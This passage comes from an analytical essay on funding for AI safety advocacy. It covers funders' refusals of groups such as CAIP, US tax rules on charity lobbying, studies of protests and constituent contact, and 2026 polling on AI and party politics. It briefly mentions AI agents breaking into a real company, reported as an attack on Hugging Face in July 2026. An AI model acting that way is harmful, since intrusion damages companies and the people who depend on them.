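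Open Philanthropy told him that it respected CAIP's policy thinking but doubted its "political aptitudes". It also said it set an especially high bar for 501(c)(4) groups because they had few potential donors, given the political sensitivities and worse tax treatment. Longview Philanthropy said it had more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators admitted mainly deferring to people in Washington.

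Green-Lowe complained that none of the funders had told him what they were measuring. He had run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which applicants knew beforehand how many points they could earn for each result. AI safety funders mostly relied on general judgment. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told him that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria, which Green-Lowe disputed with examples from other foundations. Another grantmaker worried that applicants would exploit fixed targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of low-quality meetings with junior aides.

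He suspected that the funders preferred research because researchers ran them. To test this, he looked up the staff of those four funders and of Macroscopic Ventures, which had also turned CAIP down, mostly on LinkedIn. He counted one person with clear expertise in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with minor experience such as internships. He weighted these as follows:

- **Advocacy:** 1 expert, plus 5 borderline cases at one half each, plus 10 people with minor experience at 15 percent each, for a total of 5.
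- **Research:** 15 researchers, plus the other half of the 5 borderline cases, plus half of 3 people with minor political experience who also had research backgrounds, for a total of 19.

This gives 3.8 researchers per advocate. Green-Lowe had earlier estimated that the field funded three researchers per advocate in US AI governance, and he thought the similarity was meaningful.

Researchers outnumber advocates by 2.2 to 1 if all five borderline cases count as advocates, and by 8.6 to 1 if they all count as researchers. It is harder to tell whether the staffing caused the choice of grants. An organization that considers research the best use of money will hire researchers to choose its grants, and that belief would then explain both the staff and the grants. The count also leaves out evaluators whose names the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not publish, and Green-Lowe was judging funders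 that had just turned him down.

The funders also replied that they consulted outside political experts, although Green-Lowe thought some of these were too junior to be much help. They had also started hiring their own. Open Philanthropy recruited an experienced political specialist in April 2025, shortly after it refused CAIP, and Longview Philanthropy advertised for an AI policy expert in June. One grant manager warned that public complaints like Green-Lowe's would make such people harder to recruit.

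A former CAIP employee, who agreed that advocacy needed more money, said that the group had hired too quickly and put people in the wrong jobs, and that two members of the founding team had left early after disagreements over direction. People familiar with the funders told the employee that these problems explained most of CAIP's difficulty raising money. The employee had assumed at first that funders opposed advocacy in general, but concluded that few did and that many set a very high bar.

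CAIP is also an awkward example for campaigners because it did specialist policy work. Its staff briefed aides and drafted laws, which is close to what the large funders say they like. If CAIP failed because funders prefer research, that preference works against professional lobbyists as well as organizers, and the funders' case for specialists doesn't explain it.

The dispute over AI Safety Camp involves protest more directly. The camp helps newcomers start AI safety research projects, and one of its leaders had taken part in protests with Stop AI. An outside commentator wrote that funding the camp would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy, even if the staff loved it. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the leadership's involvement in Stop AI protests was not a factor in the refusal, and that the team was quite unlikely to treat protest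 involvement on its own as a significant factor when judging a talent program. The commentator promised to correct the article.

This is direct testimony from the team lead, who knew how the team made the decision but was also defending it. It doesn't rule out donor reluctance to fund protests, since a funder may not mind the head of a research program protesting on weekends and still decline to pay for the protests. Moskovitz later supported the camp through the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with a recommended grant of $137,000.

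Funders may never seriously consider some groups. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that Coefficient Giving had shifted toward designing new projects and finding people to run them, because it was not receiving good applications for the work it wanted. This takes far more staff time per dollar than reviewing applications, and the organization closed one of its open calls to free up that time. A protest group then has nowhere to apply and has to hope that a grantmaker thinks of organizing as one of the missing projects, which seems less likely when most of the staff are researchers.

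### What tax law allows

American law puts the tightest limits on private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. A foundation that spends money on lobbying, or gives a grant earmarked for it, owes a tax of 20 percent of the amount, and much more if it fails to correct the mistake. But it may give unearmarked general support to a public charity that lobbies, and it may fund the part of a project that is not lobbying. If a project costs $200,000 and $50,000 of that is lobbying, foundations can safely pay for the other $150,000.

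The charity also has its own lobbying limit. By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of what a 501(c)(3) does, and nobody knows exactly how much counts as substantial. Most charities can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the formula in section 501(h) of the tax code, which bases the limit on their annual charitable spending.

| Yearly spending | Share allowed for lobbying | Amount for a charity spending $1 million |
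|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | None |
| Above $1.5 million | 5%, until total lobbying reaches $1 million | None |

A charity that spends $1 million a year may therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, or $43,750, may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators. The rest can go to direct lobbying, in which the charity makes its case to legislators and their staff. A charity that goes over either limit owes a 25 percent tax on the excess, and one that goes far over for several years can lose its tax exemption.

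Many AI protests don't meet all the usual conditions for counting toward the separate grassroots limit, so the limit may be less of an obstacle to mass mobilization than it looks. Under the formula, a message to the public is usually grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a position on it and encourages people to contact legislators.

| Activity | Does it count as lobbying? |
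|---|---|
| Marching to Anthropic to ask its chief executive to promise a conditional pause | No, because a company is not a legislature |
| Asking a crowd to call their senators in support of a named AI bill | Yes, grassroots lobbying |
| Asking the group's own members to make the same calls | Yes, but direct lobbying, so the larger limit applies |
| Asking a mayor to use existing emergency powers | No, because this is executive action |
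| Asking a city's supervisors to pass an emergency resolution on AI | Yes |
| Rallying for a pause treaty before the US government starts negotiating one | Generally no |
| Rallying for that treaty once negotiations have begun | Yes, if the rally also meets the other conditions |

The treaty rule is particularly useful to pause campaigns. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts as legislation under the lobbying rules once the president's representative begins negotiating it. Until then, a charity can usually campaign for the treaty without using any of its lobbying allowance.

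The formula also covers only spending, so if a thousand unpaid volunteers each visit a congressional office, only what the charity spends on organizing and supporting them counts toward the limit. In late 2024, PauseAI US planned to spend just under $300,000 a year, which would have allowed a little under $60,000 for lobbying, including almost $15,000 for grassroots lobbying. Its planned event costs were at most $15,000, though staff time spent on grassroots lobbying would also count toward that limit. By late 2025 it projected a budget of $440,000, which would raise the limits to $88,000 for all lobbying and $22,000 for grassroots lobbying.

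Specialists do have one legal advantage over protesters, because two exceptions to the lobbying rules can cover their work but would not cover a march outside the Capitol for a bill. A charity can publish research that supports or opposes a bill without counting it as lobbying, provided the research sets out the facts fully and fairly, is widely available and does not directly urge readers to act. Technical advice to a legislative committee that has requested it in writing is also exempt.

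Civil disobedience creates a different problem because it can disqualify a group from tax-exempt status. In 1975 the Internal Revenue Service refused that status to an antiwar group that mainly sponsored protests where it urged people to break local laws. A group that blocks the entrances to AI companies would face the same objection, but one that organizes lawful marches would not.

A 501(c)(4) can lobby without these limits, but it has fewer sources of money. Foundations cannot fund its lobbying, and the donor-advised funds that many wealthy people give through generally can't or won't support it. The former CAIP employee estimated that such rules closed off about 38 percent of American giving. This is probably why Open Philanthropy told CAIP that donors were scarce.

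Individual donors can avoid these legal limits if they are willing to give up the tax deduction. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund, which lobbies, and $289,000 for the charity itself. The money came from Tallinn, an Estonian who may have less use for an American tax deduction than Moskovitz does.

### What each explanation predicts

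Tax law does not appear to be the main cause, because it restricts lobbying more than lawful protest, yet large funders have generally been more willing to support professional lobbyists in Washington than protests outside company offices. The law can explain why a group like CAIP struggled and why Humans in Control wanted 501(c)(4) money, but a foundation could have given PauseAI US a general support grant once it became a charity. An American foundation would need to do more paperwork to fund PauseAI Global, which is a Dutch foundation, though the grants recommended in 2026 went directly to the Dutch entity.

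If Open Philanthropy's staff were protecting Anthropic, they would probably also refuse to fund specialists who pushed for rules the company disliked. Muehlhauser has said that groups his team supported regularly proposed policies that almost all frontier companies seemed to oppose, along with some that the companies supported. He didn't list those policies, and a colleague's examples of grantees criticizing AI companies included journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Comparing the applicants Open Philanthropy accepted with those it refused would help show whether opposition to Anthropic predicted the decision, but outsiders can't do this because they don't know who applied.

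If Good Ventures' preferences were decisive, we would expect Open Philanthropy's staff to have liked some protest groups and referred them to other donors. Muehlhauser described doing this for right-of-center policy work, but neither he nor his critics gave an example involving protest. If staff backgrounds were decisive instead, different evaluators would direct the same donors' money to different groups.

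In 2026, Moskovitz's money reached PauseAI Global through a fund whose evaluators come from outside Coefficient Giving, and where a few enthusiastic supporters can be enough to win an applicant a grant. This suggests that the choice of evaluators matters more than the donors' investments. But this is only one case, and other things had changed since Open Philanthropy turned Elmore away in 2023. The money went to PauseAI Global rather than her group, it had new leaders and a longer record, and AI agents had broken into a real company in the summer of 2026. Evaluators who would have rejected a pause campaign in 2023 might have accepted this one.

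## Whether protests and constituent contact change policy

Even a funder with no shares in AI companies and no dislike of marches would want to know whether marches work. This is hard to measure because people tend to protest when opinion is already moving their way. If a county holds a large rally and later votes for the protesters' party, the rally may have changed some votes, or opinion in the county may have led to both. Nobody can assign protests to towns at random, so the best studies rely on chance events, usually rain, that made some protests smaller than others.

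### Rain and the Tea Party

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on April 15, 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, in 542 counties. The argument has four steps:

1. Some counties were wet that day and others were dry. Once the researchers allow for how often it rains in each county in April, which counties got wet was a matter of luck.
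2. Fewer people go to a rally in the rain. On average 0.16 percent of a county's population attended, and rain lowered this by 0.082 percentage points, or about half.
3. If wet and dry counties later vote differently, and the rain could have made that difference only by keeping people away from the rallies, then the rallies caused it.
4. Dividing the difference in votes by the difference in attendance gives the effect of each additional protester.

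In the 2010 House elections, about 15 percent of the population voted Republican in the average county, and that share was 1.04 percentage points lower where rain had fallen on the rallies. Rain also reduced attendance by 0.082 percent of the population, and dividing 1.04 by 0.082 gives roughly the paper's estimate of 12.6 additional Republican votes for each additional protester. Democratic votes barely changed, which suggests that the rallies brought out Republicans more than they converted Democrats.

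The rallies also seem to have affected Congress. The American Conservative Union scores representatives from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way on selected bills. In 2010, representatives whose districts had dry rallies scored 3 to 4 points higher than those whose districts had rainy ones. That is about one more conservative vote each, out of the 24 scored that year. Democratic incumbents were also about 9 percentage points more likely to retire if the rally in their district had been dry.

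The study suggests that protests can work by building local organizations, an effect campaigners don't always emphasize. Counties where the rallies stayed dry had about 13 percent more local Tea Party organizers a year later, and their 2010 rallies were roughly twice as large as they would otherwise have been. Madestam and colleagues doubt that the rallies worked mainly by showing politicians how many people cared, because a crowd kept small by rain is weak evidence of local opinion. They think people met at the rallies, formed groups and then persuaded their neighbors. If so, PauseAI's plan to train organizers may matter more than the signals to politicians that it borrows from Charles Tilly.

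### Where the method fails

The third step is the weak one because rain might affect later politics in ways other than by changing the size of the crowd. Madestam and colleagues note that a wet rally may be dull for the people who come, and that reporters may skip it. In either case, some of the effect attributed to crowd size would really come from the rally's mood or press coverage. The paper also estimates the national effect at 3.2 to 5.8 million additional Republican votes, or about seven per protester rather than twelve. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

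Neighboring counties also tend to share the same weather, so the study's 2,758 counties provide less information than 2,758 independent observations would. Researchers check for this with placebo tests, in which they repeat the analysis as if the protest had happened on another date. If rain on an unrelated day also "predicts" the election, the method is picking up something besides the protest.

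In *Do protests work?* (2025), Michael Dickens reviewed five studies that use weather this way. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US and would prefer to find that protests work. He reported that the Tea Party study passed its placebo tests because rain on the actual protest date had a larger effect than rain on almost any of 627 other dates.

The best-known study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests found that they raised the Democratic vote, but it did not pass a placebo test. In six of nine placebo periods, the weather also had a statistically significant "effect" on the election. Rain in the two weeks from April 29, before the protests started, predicted the result nearly as well as rain during them. One possible reason is that a wet June often follows a wet May. Dickens was not convinced and left the study out of his main calculations.

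Using rain to estimate a protest's effect also works only if rain keeps people at home. It didn't for the 2017 Women's March, so researchers used a statistical procedure to choose other weather variables that predicted attendance. They found that women running for Congress did better where the march was larger. The finding may be right, but the more freedom researchers have to choose their variables, the easier it is to find an effect by chance.

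A study of the first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970, had much cleaner placebo tests. Rain that day predicted weaker support for environmental spending and more birth defects about a decade later, while rain on the surrounding days predicted neither. The effect on opinion was larger among people who were under 20 at the time. An effect that takes ten years to appear is of little use to campaigners who expect superintelligence sooner.

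Studies that use rainfall to estimate the effects of protests can also understate those effects, because they compare rainy places with dry ones. If television coverage of a march changes minds everywhere, opinion shifts in rainy and dry counties alike, and the comparison doesn't measure that shift.

### Violence and the civil rights movement

Campaigners often cite Omar Wasow's 2020 study of Black-led protests in the 1960s, which found that nonviolent protests helped the Democrats and violent ones hurt them. The evidence on violent protests is stronger. According to Dickens, Wasow used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests only, and found that they lowered the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.5. For nonviolent protests, he compared counties that had them with similar counties that didn't. The counties with protests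 may already have been moving toward the Democrats, and matching on population or race can't rule this out.

So the study is better evidence that violence backfires than that peaceful protest works. It supports PauseAI's strict rule on nonviolence, but it also gives a funder some reason to worry about protests where a few participants might turn violent even if the organizers forbid it.

### Fourteen protest waves

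All of these studies began with a movement that was already famous. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, instead began with a list of nearly every American protest between January 2017 and May 2022, about 110,000 events. From these they picked out 14 sudden waves of protest on a subject, including the Women's Marches, the climate strikes and the March for Our Lives against gun violence. They used Twitter posts, Google searches and large surveys to see what changed after each wave began, nationally and in the counties with the most protest.

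Posts and searches about the protests' subject jumped, then returned to normal within two weeks. Policy views and voting intentions mostly did not change. For most of the protest waves, Gethin and Pons report precise null effects, meaning that the data rule out all but a small change.

The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the killing of George Floyd. They shifted views on racial discrimination and helped the Democrats, though these results depended somewhat on the statistical method. The protests' size doesn't explain the exception, because the 2017 and 2018 Women's Marches and the March for Our Lives all drew more people. Exceptional media coverage may explain it. The protests' effects are also hard to separate from those of the killing itself, which people across the world had seen on video.

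The paper's revised version, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, also covers legislation. It again finds that most protest waves had minimal effects, but that Black Lives Matter increased legislative activity on racial issues. New legislation doesn't necessarily change practice. Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* describes cities that adopted policing reforms after protests but failed to carry them out, and state legislatures that determined whether local reforms survived.

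The results for the 14 waves do not necessarily contradict those for the Tea Party. Gethin and Pons looked for changes soon after each wave began, whereas the Tea Party results came a year and a half after the protests, when local groups had turned to fundraising and elections. Gethin and Pons also describe many recent movements as spontaneous and short of stable leadership. A campaigner can reasonably conclude that protest works when an organization is there to make use of it, and PauseAI says it wants to build one. But this conclusion comes from comparing a few movements that differed in many other ways, and nobody has tested it directly.

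The revised paper also offers funders some reassurance, since it finds that protests generally don't cause a political backlash unless they become violent. Most peaceful protests are more likely to have no effect than to backfire.

### Reviews written for donors

Donors who want an overview have mostly relied on Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. Its 2022 literature review, by James Özden and Sam Glover, rated how confident a reader should be in various claims:

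| Claim about protest movements | Confidence |
|---|---|
| They can have significant short-term effects | Strong |
| They can shift voting by 2 to 5 percent | Medium |
| They can shift public opinion by up to 10 percent | Medium |
| They can influence media coverage and public discussion | Medium |
| They can influence policy | Low, mixed evidence |
| They can influence what policymakers believe | Low, little evidence |
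| They can have significant long-term effects on opinion | Low, little evidence |

The review's confidence is lowest for effects on policy and policymakers, which matter most to a funder of AI policy. These claims are also only about what protests can do. One successful movement is enough to show that protests can shift votes, but a donor needs to know how often they do.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on Social Change Lab's *Protest movements* objected that the review rated the strength of evidence by counting the studies that supported each conclusion. This is a problem because ten studies that share a flaw are not much better than one. Some of his criticisms, but not all, were conceded in the reply. Dickens also thought the review relied too heavily on weak studies, though he found that its overall ratings held up.

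Dickens then combined the better studies. For three nonviolent protests (the Tea Party, the Women's March and Earth Day), he estimated an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points in votes. For Earth Day, he used support for environmental spending in place of votes. He put the probability that protests work in certain contexts at 90 percent.

Researchers may not publish studies that find no effect, so Dickens also repeated the calculation with an imaginary study added for each real one, equally precise but with an effect of zero. The average gain halved to 0.8 points and was only just statistically significant. His estimate of the effect per protester, which rested on two studies, was no longer significant. He called this test deliberately conservative, and it probably is. He also acknowledged that he had not fixed his methods in advance and was learning to do this kind of analysis as he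 went.

Reviews from organizations that fund protest need more caution. The Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a finding that US states with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, while the number of environmental lobbying organizations made no significant difference. The protests may not have caused the lower emissions, because people in some states care more about the climate and may both protest more and pollute less. The study controlled for residents' ideology, but this doesn't fully rule out that explanation.

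### Emails, calls and briefings

Researchers can test constituent contact much more directly than protest because they can randomly choose which legislators hear from voters. Daniel Bergan, a communication scholar at Michigan State University, has done this twice. He told MSUToday (2023) that he worked with coalitions already asking citizens to contact their legislators about major bills.

Bergan's first experiment, published in 2009, took place in New Hampshire. Dickens reports in *Writing Your Representatives* that legislators in the treatment group received about three emails each, and that support for the bill was 20 percentage points higher among them. Bergan called the effect "substantial" in his conclusion, which is reprinted in Better Democracy NZ's *Does grassroots lobbying work?* (2009). So few emails may have had an effect because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about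 3,000 people and probably gets little mail.

Bergan and Cole later ran a similar experiment with phone calls in Michigan. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators who received calls were 11 to 12 percent more likely to support the bill, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Each of these legislators received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and the effect was slightly weaker for those who received 65. The experiment was too small to tell whether that difference was due to chance, but calls beyond the first couple of dozen may add little.

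Each experiment covered one bill in one state. A 20-point effect from three emails is also suspiciously large, and striking results from small experiments often shrink in replications. The Michigan experiment was a partial replication, and its effect was a little over half as large.

Professional lobbying has done worse in experiments. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, a disabled veteran well known in a southern legislature briefed randomly chosen members on bills about veterans. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to support it on Twitter. None of the lobbyists had a measurable effect.

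In the first experiment, a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information about the same bills. Their support rose by about 4 percentage points once the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills. Camp and colleagues concluded that information can change a legislator's position but that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists. They also cite an earlier experiment in which calls from an interest group's employee did not affect state legislators, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

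| Who made contact | Where | Effect on legislators' support |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents, about 3 emails each | New Hampshire | +20 percentage points |
| Constituents, 22 to 65 calls each | Michigan | +11 to 12 percent |
| Citizen advocate, meeting in person | Southern state | None measurable |
| Legislature's own staff member, meeting in person | Southern state | About +4 percentage points |
| College lobbyist and trade association president, in writing | Northern state | None measurable |

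These experiments challenge funders who prefer specialists on the grounds that specialists' results are easier to trace. By the standard many funders apply to protest, the evidence for outside briefings is no better than the evidence for protest and may be worse. But the experiments tested only one or two contacts, and lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships that take years to build. The staff member's success also supports helping people who understand AI get jobs inside government, which the large funders do pay for.

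In a survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, congressional staff said that visits from constituents influenced them most, followed by personal messages, then lobbyists, then form letters. Staff had an obvious reason to say that voters matter more than lobbyists, but it seems plausible that visits influence them more than personal messages, and personal messages more than form letters. This suggests that PauseAI US's district meetings are more effective than emails that take less than a minute to send.

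### What a changed vote might cost

Dickens used the two constituent experiments to estimate cost. He assumed effects somewhat smaller than Bergan found, and used past votes to work out how often a shift of a few percentage points would have changed whether a bill passed. For Congress, he scaled up the number of messages by population, then doubled it because members of Congress hear from more people.

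| Legislature | Messages needed to change one outcome (median) | Cost (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 17,000 | $440,000 |
| California | Not given | $3.1 million |
| US Congress | 2.2 million | $58 million |

These figures are very uncertain. For Congress, Dickens was 90 percent confident that the cost lay between $4 million and $500 million. In his model, 19,000 messages would have about a 1 percent chance of changing a vote in Congress, but he did not mean that a campaign could secure a law by sending two million. If PauseAI had sent 5,000 emails to Congress about one bill, the chance would have been about a quarter of 1 percent.

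The cost is about $26 per message, all of it the value of the volunteers' time. Dickens set that value fairly high because he expected his readers to earn more than average. A donor doesn't pay for the volunteers' time but does pay the organizers who recruit them, and the model omits that expense. If an organization spent its entire annual budget of $300,000 producing 19,000 messages about a single bill, the donor would pay $30 million per changed outcome, on top of the volunteers' time.

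The model treats each message as equally useful, although the Michigan results are weak evidence that later calls add less. It also assumes that effects from state legislatures carry over to Congress after an adjustment for size. In New Hampshire, three emails were about one per thousand constituents. At that rate, a US House district of roughly 760,000 people would send about 760 messages. Dickens thinks a member of Congress may now get about 3,000 messages a week, so 760 would be noticeable but might not stand out.

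Dickens said he would probably pay $58 million for a federal version of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI. He said he would rather spend $30 million that way than on more technical research, though he thought the choice was far from obvious and suspected that other political work might be better still. His estimate is mainly useful for showing which numbers a funder would need to know.

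### From these studies to AI

None of these studies is about AI, and most of the protests in them were much larger than the AI protests. The smallest protest wave that Gethin and Pons studied drew a little under 30,000 people, about a hundred times as many as the London march in February 2026. The average Tea Party rally had 815 participants, more than twice as many as the London march, and hundreds of these rallies took place on the same day. If Stop the AI Race's San Francisco march in March 2026 had drawn the Tea Party's average share of the population, it would have had about 1,300 marchers rather than the 189 on its event page.

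Faunalytics' *Protest Movements*, a summary of Social Change Lab's work for animal advocates, says that the protests researchers have studied are exceptionally large and that the average animal advocacy group may be better off with other tactics.

If the Tea Party estimate of 12.6 votes per protester applied to San Francisco, the 189 marchers would have produced about 2,400 additional votes, but it is unclear for whom. The Tea Party's supporters could vote Republican, but most voters concerned about AI have no obvious choice, because both parties contain supporters and opponents of strict rules. Higher turnout helps a cause only if its supporters know which candidate to choose. Voter guides and endorsements might solve this.

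Many AI protests also target companies rather than politicians. Anthropic's chief executive doesn't depend on voters, so studies of elections provide very little evidence about whether a march to his office will change what he does.

The findings on constituent contact apply better to AI. State legislators vote on AI bills, and most probably hear little about them from voters. The Australian politician's staffer claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI, so a handful of letters might stand out in that office, as in New Hampshire. Legislators with no settled view on a technical subject may also be easier to persuade than those who have voted on it for years. But a well-funded industry opposes strict AI rules, and its lobbyists could respond to a few dozen calls with their own campaign.

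A treaty is the hardest policy to win through protests and constituent contact. The legislators in Bergan's study had to decide how to vote on one state bill, while a pause treaty needs several governments to agree, including at least one that does not hold competitive elections. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the United States has a 10 percent chance of signing and China has a 10 percent chance of signing if the United States does. The chance of a treaty between them is then 1 percent. If American campaigners doubled the chance of the United States signing, the chance of a treaty would rise only to 2 percent. They might also make China more willing to sign, since it would have less reason to fear being the only country to pause, but no study of protest or constituent contact has measured such an effect.

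The evidence gives funders a fair reason to try organizing constituents around particular state bills. It gives much less reason to expect marches of a few hundred people to change policy by themselves, though they may still be worth holding if they recruit organizers. It also does not show that specialist briefings are a proven alternative.

### Results that would change minds

In the most useful experiment, which would be affordable, an AI safety group would choose bills in several state legislatures and pick at random which legislators its volunteers call. To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support, it would need about 390 legislators who receive calls and 390 who don't. At 22 calls to each legislator in the first group, volunteers would make about 8,600 calls. The US House has only 435 members, so an experiment there could reliably detect only effects of about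 13 points or more.

A better version of the experiment would also test whether briefings work only with pressure from constituents, as the story of the MEP who believed the briefing but had no letters from voters suggests. Some legislators would get only a briefing, some only calls, some both and some neither. If PauseAI is right, briefings will achieve little alone and much more when constituents have called first. Testing the combination properly would take roughly four times as many legislators, so several groups would probably have to run the experiment together over more than one session.

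If constituent calls raised support for AI bills by 10 points, even among legislators whom specialists had already briefed, a skeptical funder would have little reason to keep paying only for briefings. A gain of 1 or 2 points would be less persuasive, especially if the organizers' salaries were high. For marches, the funder could ask how many first-time participants were still organizing a year later, since the Tea Party rallies seem to have had their effect by getting people to stay involved. A group that turned 300 marchers into 30 active organizers would have a much better case for funding than one that drew 1,000 people who never came back.

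Campaigners should worry if briefings alone persuaded legislators as much as briefings combined with constituent calls, because the calls would be adding nothing to what specialists already do. They should also expect less from marches if tens of thousands of people marched for a pause and survey results and local groups were unchanged six months later. They could still argue that neither result shows what an organized public would do after a disaster, but that argument could be tested only if they said beforehand what they expected to happen and how soon.

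## Whether campaigns polarize the issue or harm moderate allies

A campaign can do harm even if it changes few votes. Voters might split along party lines on AI, making it harder to pass a law that needs support from both parties. Disruptive groups might cause moderate ones to lose support, and a violent act might discredit everyone who warns about AI. These dangers have different causes, so a funder could reasonably worry about one and not the others.

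### Opinion by party

Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI in a September 2026 survey, but majorities of both thought it was too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that the polling center AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. The Republican majority is thin given the margin of error, which was 2.9 points for the whole sample and must have been larger for Republicans alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) put the Republican share at "only about half".

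The parties agreed more on what the government should do. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties, and about as many wanted to protect workers. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while economic growth and competition with China mattered more to Republicans. A campaign's arguments could therefore affect how partisan it becomes. For example, a march about losing control of AI starts from a concern both parties share, which may not be true of a march about data centers' water use.

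Earlier polls found a similar pattern. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a presentation by a firm that tests which messages help Democrats, breaks down some answers by how people voted in 2024. According to a news story carried by techyes (2026), an Ipsos poll found that more than 60 percent of both parties favored slowing AI down.

| Survey | View | Democrats | Republicans |
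|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% |
| Blue Rose, March 11, 2026 | Helping workers who lose jobs to AI matters more than incentives for tech companies | 67% (Harris voters) | 50% (Trump voters) |
| Blue Rose, March 11, 2026 | Tech companies should not make unlimited profits from AI and should pay for the jobs it eliminates | 64% (Harris voters) | 46% (Trump voters) |
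| Ipsos, early 2026 | The government should regulate AI, and development should slow down | Over 60% | Over 60% |

Even where the partisan gap is widest, Republicans mostly lean the same way as Democrats. Only 24 percent of Trump voters preferred incentives for tech companies over help for workers, and the rest either chose help or were unsure.

Voters also hadn't decided which party to trust on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. On a fully polarized issue, most partisans would say they trust their own party more.

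A pause has less public support than a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, in which views did not closely follow party. Most people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Only an agreement that also slowed China would satisfy people who want to slow AI and stay ahead of China. That favors the treaty PauseAI demands over a unilateral halt, provided the public believes China would comply.

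### What moved opinion

Voters' views on the pace of AI seem to have changed much less during 2026 than how much they cared about it. Early in the year, 57 percent of people in a Blue Rose survey said AI was moving too fast, 26 percent said the pace was right, 2 percent said it was too slow, and 15 percent weren't sure. Excluding those who weren't sure, 67 percent said it was too fast. In AP-NORC's September survey, where nearly everyone picked an answer, 64 percent said so. The pollsters used different methods, which could hide a modest shift, but there is no sign of a large one.

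AI's salience to voters, by contrast, rose sharply. Blue Rose's presentation ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues by importance to voters. In September David Shor of Blue Rose reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. After that rise it ranked 22nd, about level with crime, he said in an exchange relayed by the blogger Zvi. Shor also reported that 64 percent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many of them evidently still ranked 21 other issues higher, which is why a politician could agree with them without acting.

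The jump followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8. His resignation thread had 173 million views by September 25 (Johnston 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). PauseAI's protests that week were in European cities, so they are unlikely to have influenced American voters.

Incidents are a more plausible explanation. Pollsters at The Argument, a magazine that surveys voters, think the dangers of AI seem theoretical to people until they see an effect on their own lives, and that a crisis could then change opinion quickly. But the agents' attack on Hugging Face was public in July, and the sharpest rise came in September, after an insider's warning. The attack may have made people more willing to believe him, but a single sequence of events isn't enough to separate the effect of the attack from that of the warning.

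Coxon's success also counts against the view that extinction is a poor subject for a campaign. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomized study of 3,467 British adults who read about different harms from AI. Human extinction did the least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. The article contrasts PauseAI's London march with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that stopped a planned data center with just over 1,800 signatures. But the study measured willingness to act, while Shor measured how much an issue matters to voters, so a warning about extinction may get people's attention without persuading them to act.

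Party leaders could still divide voters. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain from it, and he called fears of AI "taking over the World" a hoax. In the AP-NORC survey, taken within weeks of these statements, most Republicans still said AI was moving too fast. Two or three weeks is a short time for voters to adopt a leader's view, so asking the same question in 2027 would be a much better test.

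Leaders on the left were moving the other way. In September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, is the House sponsor, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Zvi writes that Casar took up the subject after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bestseller by MIRI's leaders. In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate nominee in Michigan, also called for a ban on superintelligence, Hashim and Irwin reported.

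A funder who avoids protest because it might make AI a Democratic cause should consider that a book helped bring these politicians to their positions, and that some large donors already support groups like MIRI.

Democrats also have an electoral reason to adopt the issue. Blue Rose compared more than 1,000 political videos in survey experiments between January 2025 and March 2026, and populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than those on other topics. Campaign consultants can act on that result even if no one protests. Democrats probably became more tempted to treat AI as their own issue after the November elections, which gave them both chambers of Congress from January 2027. But Trump can veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would still need many Republican votes.

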